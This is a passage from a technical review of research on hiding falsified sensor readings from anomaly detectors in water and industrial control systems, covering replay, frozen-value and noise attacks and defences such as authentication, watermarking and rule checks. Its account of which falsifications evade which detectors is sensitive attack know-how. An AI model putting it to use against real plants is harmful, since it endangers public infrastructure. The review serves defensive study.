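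A black-box attacker limited to one PLC lowered recall less, to 0.34 on BATADAL and 0.36 on WADI. When this attacker also could not read the other PLCs' sensors, recall was 0.39 and 0.45. These are probably the most useful numbers for a defender who thinks a white-box attacker is unlikely. The detector loses about a third of its recall but still flags a substantial part of the attack data.

The offline results don't show whether the remaining alarms came early enough in each attack to help the operators.

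### Other networks and a live test

Replacing the autoencoder with another kind of neural network did not help much. Erba and colleagues rebuilt two published designs and trained them on BATADAL: a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps, and a convolutional network, which scans the sequence for short patterns. They gave both networks the false readings that the black-box method had already produced. With all sensors falsified, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the recurrent detector and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional one, and full replay reduced both to zero.

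This transfer is easier to understand than the transfer between classifiers in the power-grid experiment. The black-box method aims to produce data that looks normal in general, and all three detectors learned from the same plant's normal data by minimising the same squared error. Data that passes one detector is therefore likely to pass the others.

The team also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed, using 62 sensors read every ten seconds. After training it on 15 hours of normal operation, they left the plant undisturbed for seven hours and got two ten-minute false alarms, nearly 5% of the time. They then disturbed the plant's actuators in five ways taken from the WADI dataset. The detector caught four of the five disturbances when the readings were unaltered, but none when either the white-box or the black-box method falsified them.

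The disturbances were real, but the team simulated the falsification by altering the values without breaking into the links that carried them. The test therefore shows that suitable false readings can be computed while the plant runs, but not how hard it would be to deliver them. The team also assumed that the attacker controlled every sensor, which was the least realistic assumption in the offline tests. Five disturbances are too few to estimate a detection rate.

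### Concealment from detectors that are not neural networks

To test whether neural networks were the weak point, Erba and Tippenhauer applied white-box concealment to five detectors built on other principles (*White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2023). Erba's doctoral thesis, *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), includes the same work and gives the results on SWaT. In the table, "after" refers to the version of the attack that falsified readings throughout each disturbance.

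| Detector | Recall before | Recall after | Signals changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of one sensor from its own past | 0.29 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| Linear model of the plant | 0.69 | 0.04 | about 3 of 25 |
| Boundary drawn around normal tank levels | 0.63 | 0 | 3 tank levels |
| Typical pattern of one sensor over time | 0.64 | 0.03 | 1 of 1 |
| Rules learned from normal data | 0.68 | 0.002 | about 3 of 51 |

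These detectors failed about as badly as the autoencoder, so the weakness goes beyond neural networks. Each one tests whether the readings look normal, and an attacker who knows the test can usually find readings that pass it.

The last column may understate how many signals an attacker must control to evade the rules. Erba concludes that controlling about three is enough to evade both the linear model and the rules. This is fair for the linear model, because the attack could only change the three tank levels that the model predicts. For the rules, three is the average number of signals changed at any one moment, by an attacker who could reach all 51. The most changed at one moment was seven, and different moments may have required different signals, so the total could be larger.

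The thesis also reports a more encouraging result for BATADAL. Erba combined a linear model, which predicts tank levels from the other sensors, with a check for signals that vary unusually little. The combination had a recall of 0.96 against the black-box concealment of 2020, up from 0.61 on the unconcealed attacks. The linear model accounted for nearly all the detections of concealed attacks. Its own recall was 0.18 on the original attacks and 0.96 on the concealed ones. The concealment made readings look normal to an autoencoder but evidently broke relationships that the linear model had captured.

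The case for adding a second, different detector is weaker than this result suggests, because the concealment was not designed to evade that detector. On SWaT, an attacker who knew the linear model lowered the score of the same kind of detector from 0.69 to 0.04. A second detector makes concealment harder mainly for attackers who don't know about it, or who can't evade both detectors with the sensors they control.

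### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments still find replay harder to detect than cruder falsification. Giannubilo, Giorgeschi and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning Approach for False Data Injection Attacks Detection*, trained recurrent autoencoders on water levels from the Mincio, a river in northern Italy where a dam controls the flow towards the city of Mantua. They inserted synthetic attacks that made the water look lower than it was. When the attacks covered all the sensors, the configuration they judged best overall had an F1 score of 0.84 against random false values, 0.71 against replayed ones and 0.59 against a slow decline.

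The 0.71 is much better than the zero recall that full replay produced on BATADAL, but the two kinds of replay differ. Giannubilo and colleagues drew old readings from a chosen low range, while Erba and colleagues copied a continuous stretch of the whole plant's past. Detection also varied by location along the river. The same configuration caught all 50 replays on some sensors but only 17 on another.

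Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, again used BATADAL and kept the organisers' original concealment. Four of the seven attacks in the test period hide their effects by replaying or shifting some of the readings. An autoencoder's alarm was on for 14% to 24% of the duration of each of these four attacks. Like the other learned detectors in the comparison, the autoencoder caught the start of most attacks but stopped detecting them once the concealment took effect. An operator would see the alarm clear by itself and might easily mistake it for a glitch.

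These attackers falsified data from only part of the network, yet each attack stayed hidden for most of its duration. This agrees with the one-PLC result on BATADAL and is another reason to doubt that partial replay usually reveals an attack.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute the failure to the way a water network normally varies. Daily demand and pump switching cause most of the variation, so an autoencoder learns mainly to reproduce their patterns. A tank level replayed from another day fits these patterns, and the resulting error is small compared with the plant's ordinary fluctuations. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) adds that a network with many parameters may generalise too well and accurately reconstruct subtle falsifications that were absent from its training data.

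A detector can instead check relationships that hardly vary in normal operation. For example, two neighbouring pump stations that draw from the same main should report similar pressures at their inlets. A replayed pressure from one station may be well within its usual range and still differ from the live reading at the other. Engineers used to have to write such checks by hand for each plant. In *PIA*, a language model wrote them from a description of the network and tested them on normal data, and the finished detector ran without the language model.

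When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the checks, the alarm stayed on for 82% to 99% of each of the four concealed attacks. Overall recall on the test attacks was 0.87, compared with 0.33 for the autoencoder, at about the same precision. With checks written by the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, the alarm stayed on for only 19% of one concealed attack and 51% of another. One attack evaded every detector except during a brief transient. It falsified a tank level on its way to the controller, while the level reported to the SCADA system stayed in its normal band.

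The organisers designed their concealment years before these checks existed, so the experiment did not include an attacker who knew about them. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues argue that such an attacker would have to forge readings well beyond the component under attack, because several checks cover each one. That is plausible, but white-box tests have repeatedly undermined claims of this kind. The network is also simulated, and on a real one, worn pumps and badly calibrated sensors would make the relationships that the checks rely on less exact.

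### Authenticating the sensors

All of these attacks depend on false readings reaching the detector, so the obvious remedy is for sensors to sign their readings cryptographically. Erba and colleagues accept that fully authenticated signals would stop concealment at the process level, though with drawbacks for normal operation.

The protection has to extend all the way to the detector. Erba and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter the readings in the historian or on the detector's own computer, after any check on the network links. Authentication also can't help if the device that signs the readings is compromised, since it would sign the false ones. New equipment doesn't guarantee protection either. Erba examined products that use OPC UA, a modern industrial protocol with built-in security features, and concluded that they are often impossible to deploy securely.

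Most plants could at best authenticate some of their sensors, and the constrained experiments suggest how much that would help. On BATADAL, the white-box method reduced recall from 0.60 to 0.14 when the attacker could falsify all 43 sensors, to 0.27 with five sensors, and to 0.52 with two. The choice of sensors to authenticate matters as much as their number, because on WADI, leaving the four most useful sensors unprotected would undo much of the benefit of authenticating the other 78.

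Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, offer a way to choose. They worked with a hydraulic test rig whose 17 sensor channels feed a model that predicts the condition of parts such as the pump and the cooler. For any group of channels, they calculate how little an attacker would have to disturb the detector in order to mislead that model by a fixed amount:

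$$\Gamma = \min_{b\,:\,u^\top b = 1} \lVert J b \rVert$$

Here $b$ is a set of changes to the channels, $u$ describes how strongly each change pushes the prediction in the harmful direction, and $J$ describes how strongly each change moves the detector's residuals. A small $\Gamma$ means that a harmful change would barely move the residuals, so the channels it involves deserve checking first.

The main detector caught 83% of random corruptions of a single channel. But in 65% of the combinations of channels and predictions examined, some harmful change left the detector's residuals unchanged, to a first approximation. The detector used only eight combinations of the readings, so it missed changes that did not affect them. When it used all 85 features instead, these exact blind spots disappeared.

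The team found a median of four real failures when it checked ten cases in order of $\Gamma$, two when it started with the cases closest to an alarm, and none in random order. A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly each group affects the prediction, also yielded four, so a defender could start with that one. Both rankings need a clear definition of harm, which is easier to give for a model that predicts the state of a cooler than for a whole water network.

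### Watermarking the commands

Physical watermarking targets replay more directly. The controller adds a small random signal, known only to the defender, to its commands:

$$u_t = u_t^{*} + w_t$$

where $u_t^{*}$ is the command it would normally send and $w_t$ is the secret addition. If the command sets a pump's speed, the flow downstream should rise and fall slightly in step with $w_t$. A recording from last week contains the plant's response to last week's signal, so it won't match. As *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) describes the method, the detector checks whether the measurements reflect the system's response to the current input. This supplies the independent evidence of freshness that the autoencoder lacked.

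Erba and colleagues assumed a passive SCADA system, one that sends no commands to probe for falsified readings. They did not test probing as a defence, so their result for full replay applies only to plants without it.

Adding a watermark means the plant no longer runs exactly as its operators intended. A stronger watermark is easier to find in noisy measurements but disturbs the process more. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes several attempts to improve this trade-off, including adding the signal only periodically. According to *Dynamic Watermarking*, existing theory mostly relies on a small number of measurements and an explicit model of the plant, which learned detectors don't need.

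Water networks pose their own practical difficulties. A pump that can only be on or off leaves little room for small changes, and readings taken every 15 minutes could miss a brief response. The signal also has to stay secret, which is hard to guarantee where commands are sent unencrypted.

Watermarking is also weaker against other forms of concealment. If an attacker shifts a live reading by a constant amount, it still rises and falls with the secret signal, so detecting the shift again depends on comparing the reading with the rest of the plant.

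## Neural detectors combined with rule checks

Many plants already use fixed rules, which engineers derive from the plant's design, to compare readings with one another. For example, if a valve is open, the flow through it must exceed zero. An attacker who fools a neural detector might still break one of these rules, which is an argument for using both the detector and the rules.

If the neural detector misses 40% of attack readings, the rules miss 30%, and the misses are independent, only 12% of attack readings escape both. The misses are no longer independent if the attacker knows about both safeguards and looks for readings that pass both.

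### Predicting the next readings

A recurrent detector, unlike an autoencoder, predicts the next readings from earlier ones. It usually uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which learns what to keep in memory and what to discard. In *Adversarial attacks on time-series intrusion detection for industrial control systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020) trained an LSTM on 100-second windows of normal SWaT data.

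To catch small residuals that persist, recurrent detectors often add them up over time. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + d_t - c)$$

Here $d_t$ is the predicted value minus the actual reading, and $c$ is a small allowance for ordinary error. A second sum tracks gaps in the other direction, and the detector raises an alarm when either sum passes the sensor's threshold. Suppose the allowance is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.10. A gap of 0.03 every second adds 0.02 to the sum each time and raises an alarm in the sixth second. A single gap of 0.08 brings the sum to 0.07, which then falls back to zero without an alarm. An attacker who keeps every gap below the allowance adds nothing to the sum. Zizzo and colleagues use a variant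 that adds up only the last ten residuals.

Both teams tuned their thresholds on the attack recordings. A plant with no recorded attacks couldn't do this, so the detectors' scores on unaltered data are probably higher than such a plant would get.

### How many sensors an attacker needs

Zizzo and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.856 on SWaT, among the best published at the time. It monitored only flows, water levels, pumps and valves, because several chemical sensors had drifted between the training and test periods. The team then tightened the detector's thresholds by leaving out periods when the plant was still recovering from an earlier attack. They tested one version that read 12 sensors and another that read 26 signals, including pump and valve states.

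Their white-box attacker also knows how the plant will behave during the attack, apart from random sensor noise. The attacker falsifies the readings the detector receives from some of the sensors and succeeds only if no alarm sounds during the whole attack, which is a stricter test than lowering recall.

| | 12 sensors | 26 signals |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected without falsification | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
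| Detected attacks that falsification then hid | 23 | 27 |
| Signals falsified, on average | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Signals falsified, at most | 10 | 16 |
| Attacks still hidden from a retrained detector | 18 | 15 |

With 12 sensors monitored, one or two false signals were enough to hide 17 of the 23 attacks. The other six needed between five and ten. The number needed depended largely on how far the disturbance spread. Attacks that set off alarms on six or more sensors needed 5.63 false signals on average, and the rest needed 1.4. As with the four sensors on WADI, the team chose the signals separately for each attack, so these figures are a best case for the attacker.

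A recurrent detector compares a false reading with its previous prediction, then uses the reading as an input when predicting the next values of every sensor. This makes the attacker's task harder in one way, because a change that shrinks one residual also shifts later predictions, which the attacker's later readings must then match. Zizzo and colleagues found that changes that should have reduced the total error often increased it once the later readings had changed too.

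The carry-over can also help the attacker. In one case, four sensors had raised the alarm, and falsifying the readings of one silenced all four. The false values moved the detector's predictions for the other three closer to their actual readings. A defender therefore can't assume that a sensor will keep raising the alarm just because the attacker can't reach it.

Replay did much worse here than against the autoencoder when the attacker controlled every sensor. It needed 10.26 of the 26 signals on average, and sensor noise exposed six of the attacks. When the attacker could falsify sensors but not the reported states of pumps and valves, replay hid only two attacks, because the old readings contradicted the current states.

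Retraining the detector gave some protection. The last row of the table shows how many attacks stayed hidden from a new detector with the same design and training data. Zizzo and colleagues call this a black-box test, although the attacker knows the design, the data and the method for setting thresholds.

### What the rules caught

Jia and colleagues built recurrent detectors for SWaT and WADI. They combined the SWaT detector with 23 rules from earlier work on the plant, but had no rule checker for WADI. One of the SWaT rules requires an inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds of the tank level dropping below a set value.

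The assumed attacker has full knowledge of the neural detector but can learn only whether a given record passes the rules. The attacker alters sensor readings, and in some tests the reported states of pumps and valves, before the data reaches the PLC. Some alterations make attack data look normal, and others make normal data look like an attack.

| Data given to the SWaT detector | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
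|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| Small changes to sensors | 0.62 | 0.53 | 52.4% |
| Large changes to sensors, with changed pump and valve states | 0.12 | 0.84 | 28.8% |
| The same, adjusted to pass the rules | 0.14 | 0.76 | 39.6% |

The rules flagged 88% of the data with large changes. Jia and colleagues then searched for pump and valve states that would pass the rules, and detection accuracy rose only from 28.8% to 39.6%. By that measure, the rules reduced the attack's effect by about 11 percentage points.

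To evade the rules, the attacker has to control both the sensor readings and the reported states of pumps and valves, and needs a way to test records against the checker. Testing on the live plant could raise an alarm, so the attacker would probably need a copy of the checker.

One of the 23 rules accounted for 71% of the flagged data, and seven were never broken. If the rule that flagged the most data depended on a faulty sensor, the checker would lose much of its value.

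### False alarms behind the fall in accuracy

The fall in accuracy from 89.4% to 28.8% came mostly from false alarms, since the detector's recall hardly changed. The published scores imply that its false-positive rate rose from about 5% to 78%. After the attacker adjusted the data to pass the rules, the rate was still about 65%. Accuracy on WADI also fell, from 71.4% to 32.2%, while recall rose from 0.70 to 0.95.

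Causing false alarms can be a useful attack, since operators may start to ignore the detector or switch it off. But it does not hide a disturbance, and control room staff would notice an alarm that was on most of the time.

Precision is hard to compare across the table because the team relabeled each altered version of the data by whether its readings left the plant's acceptable range. Judging by the scores, attacks made up about 60% of the original data but only 11% of the data with the largest changes.

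The small changes to sensor readings are the better evidence of concealment, because they cut recall from 0.86 to 0.53. Jia and colleagues did not report how the rules performed against these changes. They note that the rules depend mainly on pump and valve states, and that minor changes to sensor readings don't affect their result. The rules may therefore have been least effective against the changes that hid attacks best.

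The experiment also used recordings, which can't reproduce how the PLC's response to the false values would change later readings on a live plant. Jia and colleagues did not test whether the method could support an attack that damages the plant.

### A classifier for altered data

Jia and colleagues next trained two classifiers, a small neural network and a random forest, to distinguish altered records from original ones. The classifiers added another safeguard without changing the recurrent detector.

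Both classifiers were at least 99% accurate on the kind of alteration they had trained on, but their accuracy on other kinds varied. A random forest trained on the smallest sensor changes in SWaT also recognised larger ones with 99% accuracy. Forests trained on any other kind scored between 50% and 52% on the smallest changes, where guessing would score 50% because half the records were altered. On WADI, the forest scored at least 99% in every combination of training and test alterations, but the neural network again fell to 50% in some of them.

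Defenders who try this should train on subtle alterations as well as obvious ones. But the tests left out the data that the attacker had adjusted to pass the rules, so they don't show whether the classifier would have restored detection in the hardest case. The attacker also didn't try to evade the classifier. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, warn that researchers have repeatedly proposed ways to detect altered samples, and that others later found these methods weak.

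### Adversarial training without an attack class

Adversarial training normally changes the detector itself. In the general form that Zizzo and colleagues describe in their 2019 paper, the model minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

$$\tilde{J} = \alpha J(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J(x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is an original sample, $x+\delta$ is an altered version, and $y$ is the correct answer for both, such as the label "attack" in the power-grid experiment.

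A detector trained only on normal data has no such label to learn from, which *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) identifies as the obstacle. With no anomalies in its training data, the detector is never trained on altered ones either.

The formula still works for a recurrent detector if $x$ is a stretch of normal readings and $y$ is the normal reading that follows. The model then learns to predict well even when someone has slightly altered its inputs. This should make its predictions harder to steer and reduce the kind of false alarm that Jia and colleagues provoked. But the training doesn't require a disguised attack to produce a large residual, and a model that has learned to tolerate altered inputs might even be less likely to flag some attacks.

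Another option is to create examples of the missing class. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs* distorts normal images until they no longer count as normal, then runs adversarial training on both groups. In a water plant, the equivalent might be to shift a recorded tank level while leaving the flows unchanged. If the distortions resemble rare but harmless operation, such as maintenance or running with a worn pump, the detector will learn to raise false alarms during it. If they are too crude, the detector may still miss subtle attacks.

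In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for medical sensor data only on the patients whose data was least affected by simulated attacks, which narrowed the range of data the detectors treated as normal. They then added altered samples from the same patients to keep that range from becoming too narrow. Compared with training on every patient, recall rose by 16.2% on average against black-box attacks and 3.93% against white-box ones. Precision held up for most detectors but fell for one that judges each sample by its nearest neighbours in the training data.

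These gains come from both the choice of patients and the altered samples. The attacker also knew nothing about the detector, even in the white-box tests, where "white-box" refers to the medical model the detector protects. A plant would need to apply the method carefully, because adding attack-like samples to the data that defines normal behavior can have the same effect as poisoning it.

### Generating attacks on a testbed

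Defenders with a simulator or testbed can generate real examples of attacks. In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) repeatedly attacked a simulated chemical plant and a robotic arm, and retrained a detector on the cases it got wrong. The finished detector identified 89 of 103 test attacks on the chemical plant and 38 of 44 on the arm. On the chemical plant, its false-positive rate was a third of the best competing detector's.

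So adversarial training need not increase false alarms when the examples are realistic. But to get realistic examples, the team injected more than 600 attacks, which no operator would allow on a working plant. The same generator also produced the test attacks, so the result, like that of Mustafa and colleagues on SWaT, is weaker evidence of how well the detector would catch attackers who work differently.

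In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results from a liquid-mixing testbed with commercial controllers. They trained five kinds of neural detector against an attacker that learns to disrupt the process while avoiding detection. After adversarial training, recall was 0.68–0.73 against black-box attacks but only 0.05–0.08 against white-box ones. Even in the black-box tests, about 40% of the detectors' alarms were false.

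### Stacking more safeguards

Pasikhani and colleagues also measured what each additional defence contributed. Three neural detectors with averaged scores had a recall of 0.33 across the attacks. Adjusting the thresholds to recent plant behaviour and smoothing the inputs raised it to 0.39. Adversarial training brought it to 0.49 against a fixed attacker and 0.45 against one that adapted. The best combination, which included a detector trained by trial and error, reached 0.52.

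Each addition helped a little, but the full stack still missed nearly half of the attack data. Its detectors were all neural networks trained on the same features, so they probably missed many of the same attacks. The team suggests adding simple limits in the PLC but did not test rule-based checkers.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Data-Driven Invariant Checkers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Maiti, Yoong and colleagues combined rules mined from plant records with nine checkers derived from the plant's design requirements, and tested them on SWaT. Altered data could push the mined rules' false-positive rate above 60%, but the design-based checkers detected four of the five kinds of alteration. They missed the kind that combined components in different stages that the design does not link. The attacker had studied only the plant's records, so the experiment did not test the design-based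 checkers against someone trying to evade them.

Adding rules helps only where the plant measures the quantities they check. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), which uses physical rules to screen training data, points out that such a check can exclude only data that contradicts a relation between quantities the plant measures. If no meter measures the flow out of a tank, a rule can't compare that flow with the falling level.

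Each new safeguard also adds false alarms. If two safeguards each flag 0.1% of normal readings, with no overlap, a plant that records once a second gets about 173 false flags a day instead of 86. A fair test would hold the total false-alarm rate fixed. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* does this for single detectors, comparing 11 on a simulated chemical process at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Classical methods detected six of seven disturbances perfectly, while neural detectors reached a detection rate of 0.89 or better on only two. Neural detectors also did worst on data from a real test facility. These results support pairing a neural detector with a different kind of safeguard, provided the pair outperforms the simpler method alone at the same false-alarm rate.

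## Four published detectors tested with crude false signals

In most of the earlier experiments, the attacker shaped false readings to look normal. Erba and Tippenhauer instead tested four published detectors, none of them a neural network, with signals that an engineer would reject on sight, such as a tank level that doesn't move for hours. Three of the four missed nearly every attack.

The attacker in these tests is weaker than most. They have recorded some normal operation but do not know the plant's physics or the detector's design or threshold. Erba and Tippenhauer replaced readings only during the labeled attacks.

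### Three kinds of consistency

To spatial and temporal consistency, Erba and Tippenhauer add statistical consistency, the agreement of a sensor's readings with their usual average, spread and noise. A linear model of a plant shows where the first two come from:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + D u_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the plant at moment $k$ (such as the water in each tank), $u_k$ is the set of commands, and $y_k$ is the set of readings. $C$ and $D$ determine spatial consistency, which is how readings taken at the same moment relate to one another. $A$ and $B$ determine temporal consistency, which is how the state moves from one moment to the next. The usual spread of a reading depends on all four, the commands and the noise.

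Each false signal breaks different patterns in the normal data. A constant signal holds a sensor's reading at its average, so it never jumps, but it has no spread and may contradict other sensors. Random noise has the right average and spread but jumps in ways that the water level in a tank can't. Full replay preserves the reading's normal changes over time, its average and spread, and its agreement with other sensors, except where the recording starts and stops.

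| Detector | Data it read | Recall, no falsification | Constant | Noise | Full replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | One SWaT tank level | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Mined invariants | 43 BATADAL signals | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Autoregressive model with CUSUM | One BATADAL pressure | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Support vector machine | Three simulated SWaT sensors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

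The table shows how each detector responded to the false signals. It doesn't rank the detectors, because they used different data and were tested against different attacks.

### PASAD and the average window

Aoudi, Iturbe and Almgren published PASAD, the Process-Aware Stealthy Attack Detector, in 2018. It monitors one sensor at a time. *CASAD* (2019), which adapts the method to in-car networks, describes a learning phase and a detection phase. In the learning phase, PASAD cuts the sensor's history into overlapping windows and treats each window as a point in a space with one dimension per reading. It finds a few directions that capture the regular part of the signal and projects the points onto these directions, where they form a cluster. In the detection phase, it projects the latest window in the same way and measures its distance from the cluster's centre. According to *IPAL* (2021), the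 alarm threshold is the largest distance in training.

The score can be written as

$$D(x) = \lVert U^\top (x - m) \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the latest window, $m$ is the average training window and $U$ holds the chosen directions. Erba and Tippenhauer used windows of 5,000 readings, about 83 minutes, and ten directions.

The detector fails because each entry of $m$ is an average over a long stretch of training data, so all 5,000 entries lie close to the sensor's ordinary average. A level held at that average for 83 minutes gives a window almost identical to $m$ and a score near zero. A genuine level rises and falls as the tank fills and empties, so it can score higher than the frozen one.

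Noise passes for a related reason. It spreads evenly over all 5,000 dimensions, so on average only 10/5,000 of its energy, or 0.2%, lies along the ten directions that PASAD keeps. Because PASAD discards the rest, it has trouble recognising a signal that is only noise. The same filtering helps in normal operation. In simulations, *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) found PASAD more robust to measurement noise than CUSUM, which needed recalibrating at each noise level.

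PASAD's original paper gave no exact threshold, so Erba and Tippenhauer read one off a graph. The recall of 0.63 is therefore approximate, but this hardly affects the conclusion. During the longest attack, the score on unaltered data exceeded 10 million, against a threshold of 3 million. When the level was held constant, the score was close to zero, so no sensible threshold would have detected the attack.

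### Rules that apply only when something happens

The second detector, from Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), learns its rules from records of normal operation. It describes each moment with a list of statements about the states of pumps and valves, which of a few typical rates of change a sensor shows, and how a sensor's value relates to the switching of a pump or valve. It then finds statements that regularly occur together and turns them into rules of the form "if A, then B". It raises an alarm when A holds and B doesn't.

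Unlike PASAD, this detector uses data from the whole plant and should detect disagreements between sensors, but constant readings still defeated it. Successive readings from a sensor are often identical in normal operation, so "no change" counts as typical under the rules, however long it lasts. Constant readings also show no switching, so the conditions that trigger the switching rules never occur. Erba and Tippenhauer describe the result as a system that appears to have stopped, with a detector that no longer checks its rules.

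The attacker could reduce recall to 0.01 by holding only four of the 43 signals constant. Recall was 0.44 with two held constant and 0.37 with three. Nearly all the detections apparently depended on a few signals, even though the detector had mined rules across the whole network.

Random noise in the pump and valve values contradicted the rules, and recall rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.49. When the false data instead gave the pumps and valves constant states, or states that don't exist, recall fell to 0.05, because no rule covered a state that had never occurred in training. A defender can catch some of these false signals with a simple check that rejects any value the equipment can't produce.

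### A forecast that settles on the frozen value

An autoregressive model predicts a sensor's next reading from its own recent past. The version that Erba and Tippenhauer tested uses the last 20 readings:

$$\hat{y}_t = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{20} a_i\,(y_{t-i} - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the sensor's average and the coefficients $a_i$ come from training. CUSUM then adds up the residuals, as in Jia and colleagues' detector, and raises an alarm when the sum grows too large.

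If the last 20 readings all equal $\mu$, every term in the sum is zero and the model predicts $\mu$ again. The residual is then zero, so CUSUM falls back to zero. A reading frozen at another value $c$ leaves a residual of $(1 - \sum a_i)(c - \mu)$. For a slowly changing signal, the coefficients usually add up to nearly 1, so this residual is also small. If they add up to 0.95 and the pressure reading freezes 4 metres above its average, the residual is 0.2 metres.

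The model was better at detecting full-strength noise, which it couldn't predict, but it missed noise with a smaller spread. Temporal consistency was the one property this detector should have checked well, yet it accepted signals that no pressure sensor would produce.

The detector's recall was poor from the start. Erba and Tippenhauer ran it on the single pressure sensor that revealed the most attacks, eight of 14, and it flagged only 28% of the attack data. A plant would run one such model per sensor, and a sensor still reporting real readings might raise the alarm. The test therefore corresponds to an attacker who controls everything the detector reads.

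Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, who proposed the detector in 2016, also had a different aim. They assumed an attacker who knows the model and the threshold, and measured how far that attacker could push a reading per unit of time without raising an alarm. If the false reading also reaches the controller, this limit restricts how badly the controller can be misled. It gives no protection if the attacker disturbs the pumps directly and falsifies only what the detector receives, because the reported pressure then has no connection to the real one.

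### Three sensors at two moments

The fourth detector is a support vector machine, a classifier that treats each record as a point in space and looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. Chen, Poskitt and Sun trained it in a simulator of SWaT. They got examples of abnormal behavior by making small changes to the PLC programs and recording the results. In *Learning from Mutants* (2018), their classifier detected 85% of 55 simulated attacks.

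Each record contains three sensor readings and the same three readings 100 time steps later. A false signal must therefore agree across sensors and change plausibly over time. Constant values and noise did neither, and recall stayed at 1.00.

Erba and Tippenhauer then retrained the classifier with some of these features removed. They tried two constants, each sensor's mean and its median.

| What the classifier read | Recall, no falsification | Constant mean | Constant median | Noise | Full replay |
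|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sensors, two moments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Three sensors, one moment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One sensor, two moments | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| One sensor, one moment | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The second row is the most informative. The three medians together look like an ordinary moment in the plant's operation, so a classifier given only one moment accepts them. The full classifier rejected the same three values because they hadn't changed 100 steps later. The three means were apparently an unusual combination even at a single moment, possibly by chance.

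With one sensor, the second moment didn't help. A single level can stay constant for 100 steps for many harmless reasons, and only the other sensors can show whether it should have changed.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed any of this. On unaltered data, all three reduced classifiers had an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the full version, so a developer choosing by benchmark score would have picked one of the fragile ones.

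The abnormal training examples don't explain the resilience either. When Erba and Tippenhauer trained a version on normal data only, recall under constant values and noise was still 1.00, but the false-positive rate rose from 4% to 14%. At a plant that records data once a second, that is about 12,000 false flags a day instead of 3,500.

Replaying old readings from all three sensors defeated the classifier completely, because the readings were genuine, matched each other, and changed normally over time. Partial replay was less effective, with recall of 0.96 when one sensor was replayed and 0.77 when two were.

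The perfect recall is weak evidence of how this detector would perform in a plant, because its data came from three simulated sensors and about half the test records were attacks.

### How much depends on the rebuilt detectors

Code wasn't available for the mined-invariant or autoregressive detector, so Erba and Tippenhauer rebuilt both from the published papers. They asked Feng and colleagues for the missing settings but didn't get all of them. They couldn't reproduce the published results on SWaT or WADI with their version of the mined-invariant detector, but it performed comparably on BATADAL, so they tested it there.

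A more faithful rebuild might well have started from a higher recall, but it is less likely to have withstood constant readings, because the weakness comes from the form of the rules. An "if A, then B" rule has no effect while A is false, and better settings could add rules but would not change that.

The other two detectors raise fewer doubts. PASAD's code is public, and when *IPAL* reimplemented PASAD, the results on a simulated chemical process exactly matched the original results. Chen and colleagues supplied their own classifier and data.

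None of the researchers who proposed the detectors appears to have published a direct reply. Tippenhauer, one of the people who ran the tests, had co-written the 2016 paper that proposed the autoregressive detector. Palleti, who worked on the mined invariants, and Poskitt, who worked on the support vector machine, later worked with Maiti and colleagues to add design-based checks to mined rules. In that work, they accept that rules learned only from plant records are open to manipulation, but they don't revisit these tests.

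### A second round on one dataset

Two years later, *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2022) repeated the test with six detectors, all on the BATADAL dataset. It kept three of the original four, dropped the support vector machine, and added three autoencoders. The support vector machine's resilience therefore remains untested on the same dataset as the others.

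They also chose signals that separate the three kinds of consistency more cleanly. Shuffled replay shows real sets of past readings, each from a single moment, in random order. The sensors still agree with each other, but the sequence is lost. Frozen readings repeat the last values from before the disturbance. The recall figures are from Erba's thesis, which includes the same work.

| Detector | No falsification | Shuffled replay | Frozen readings |
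|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model with CUSUM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0 |
| PASAD | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Mined invariants | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0 |
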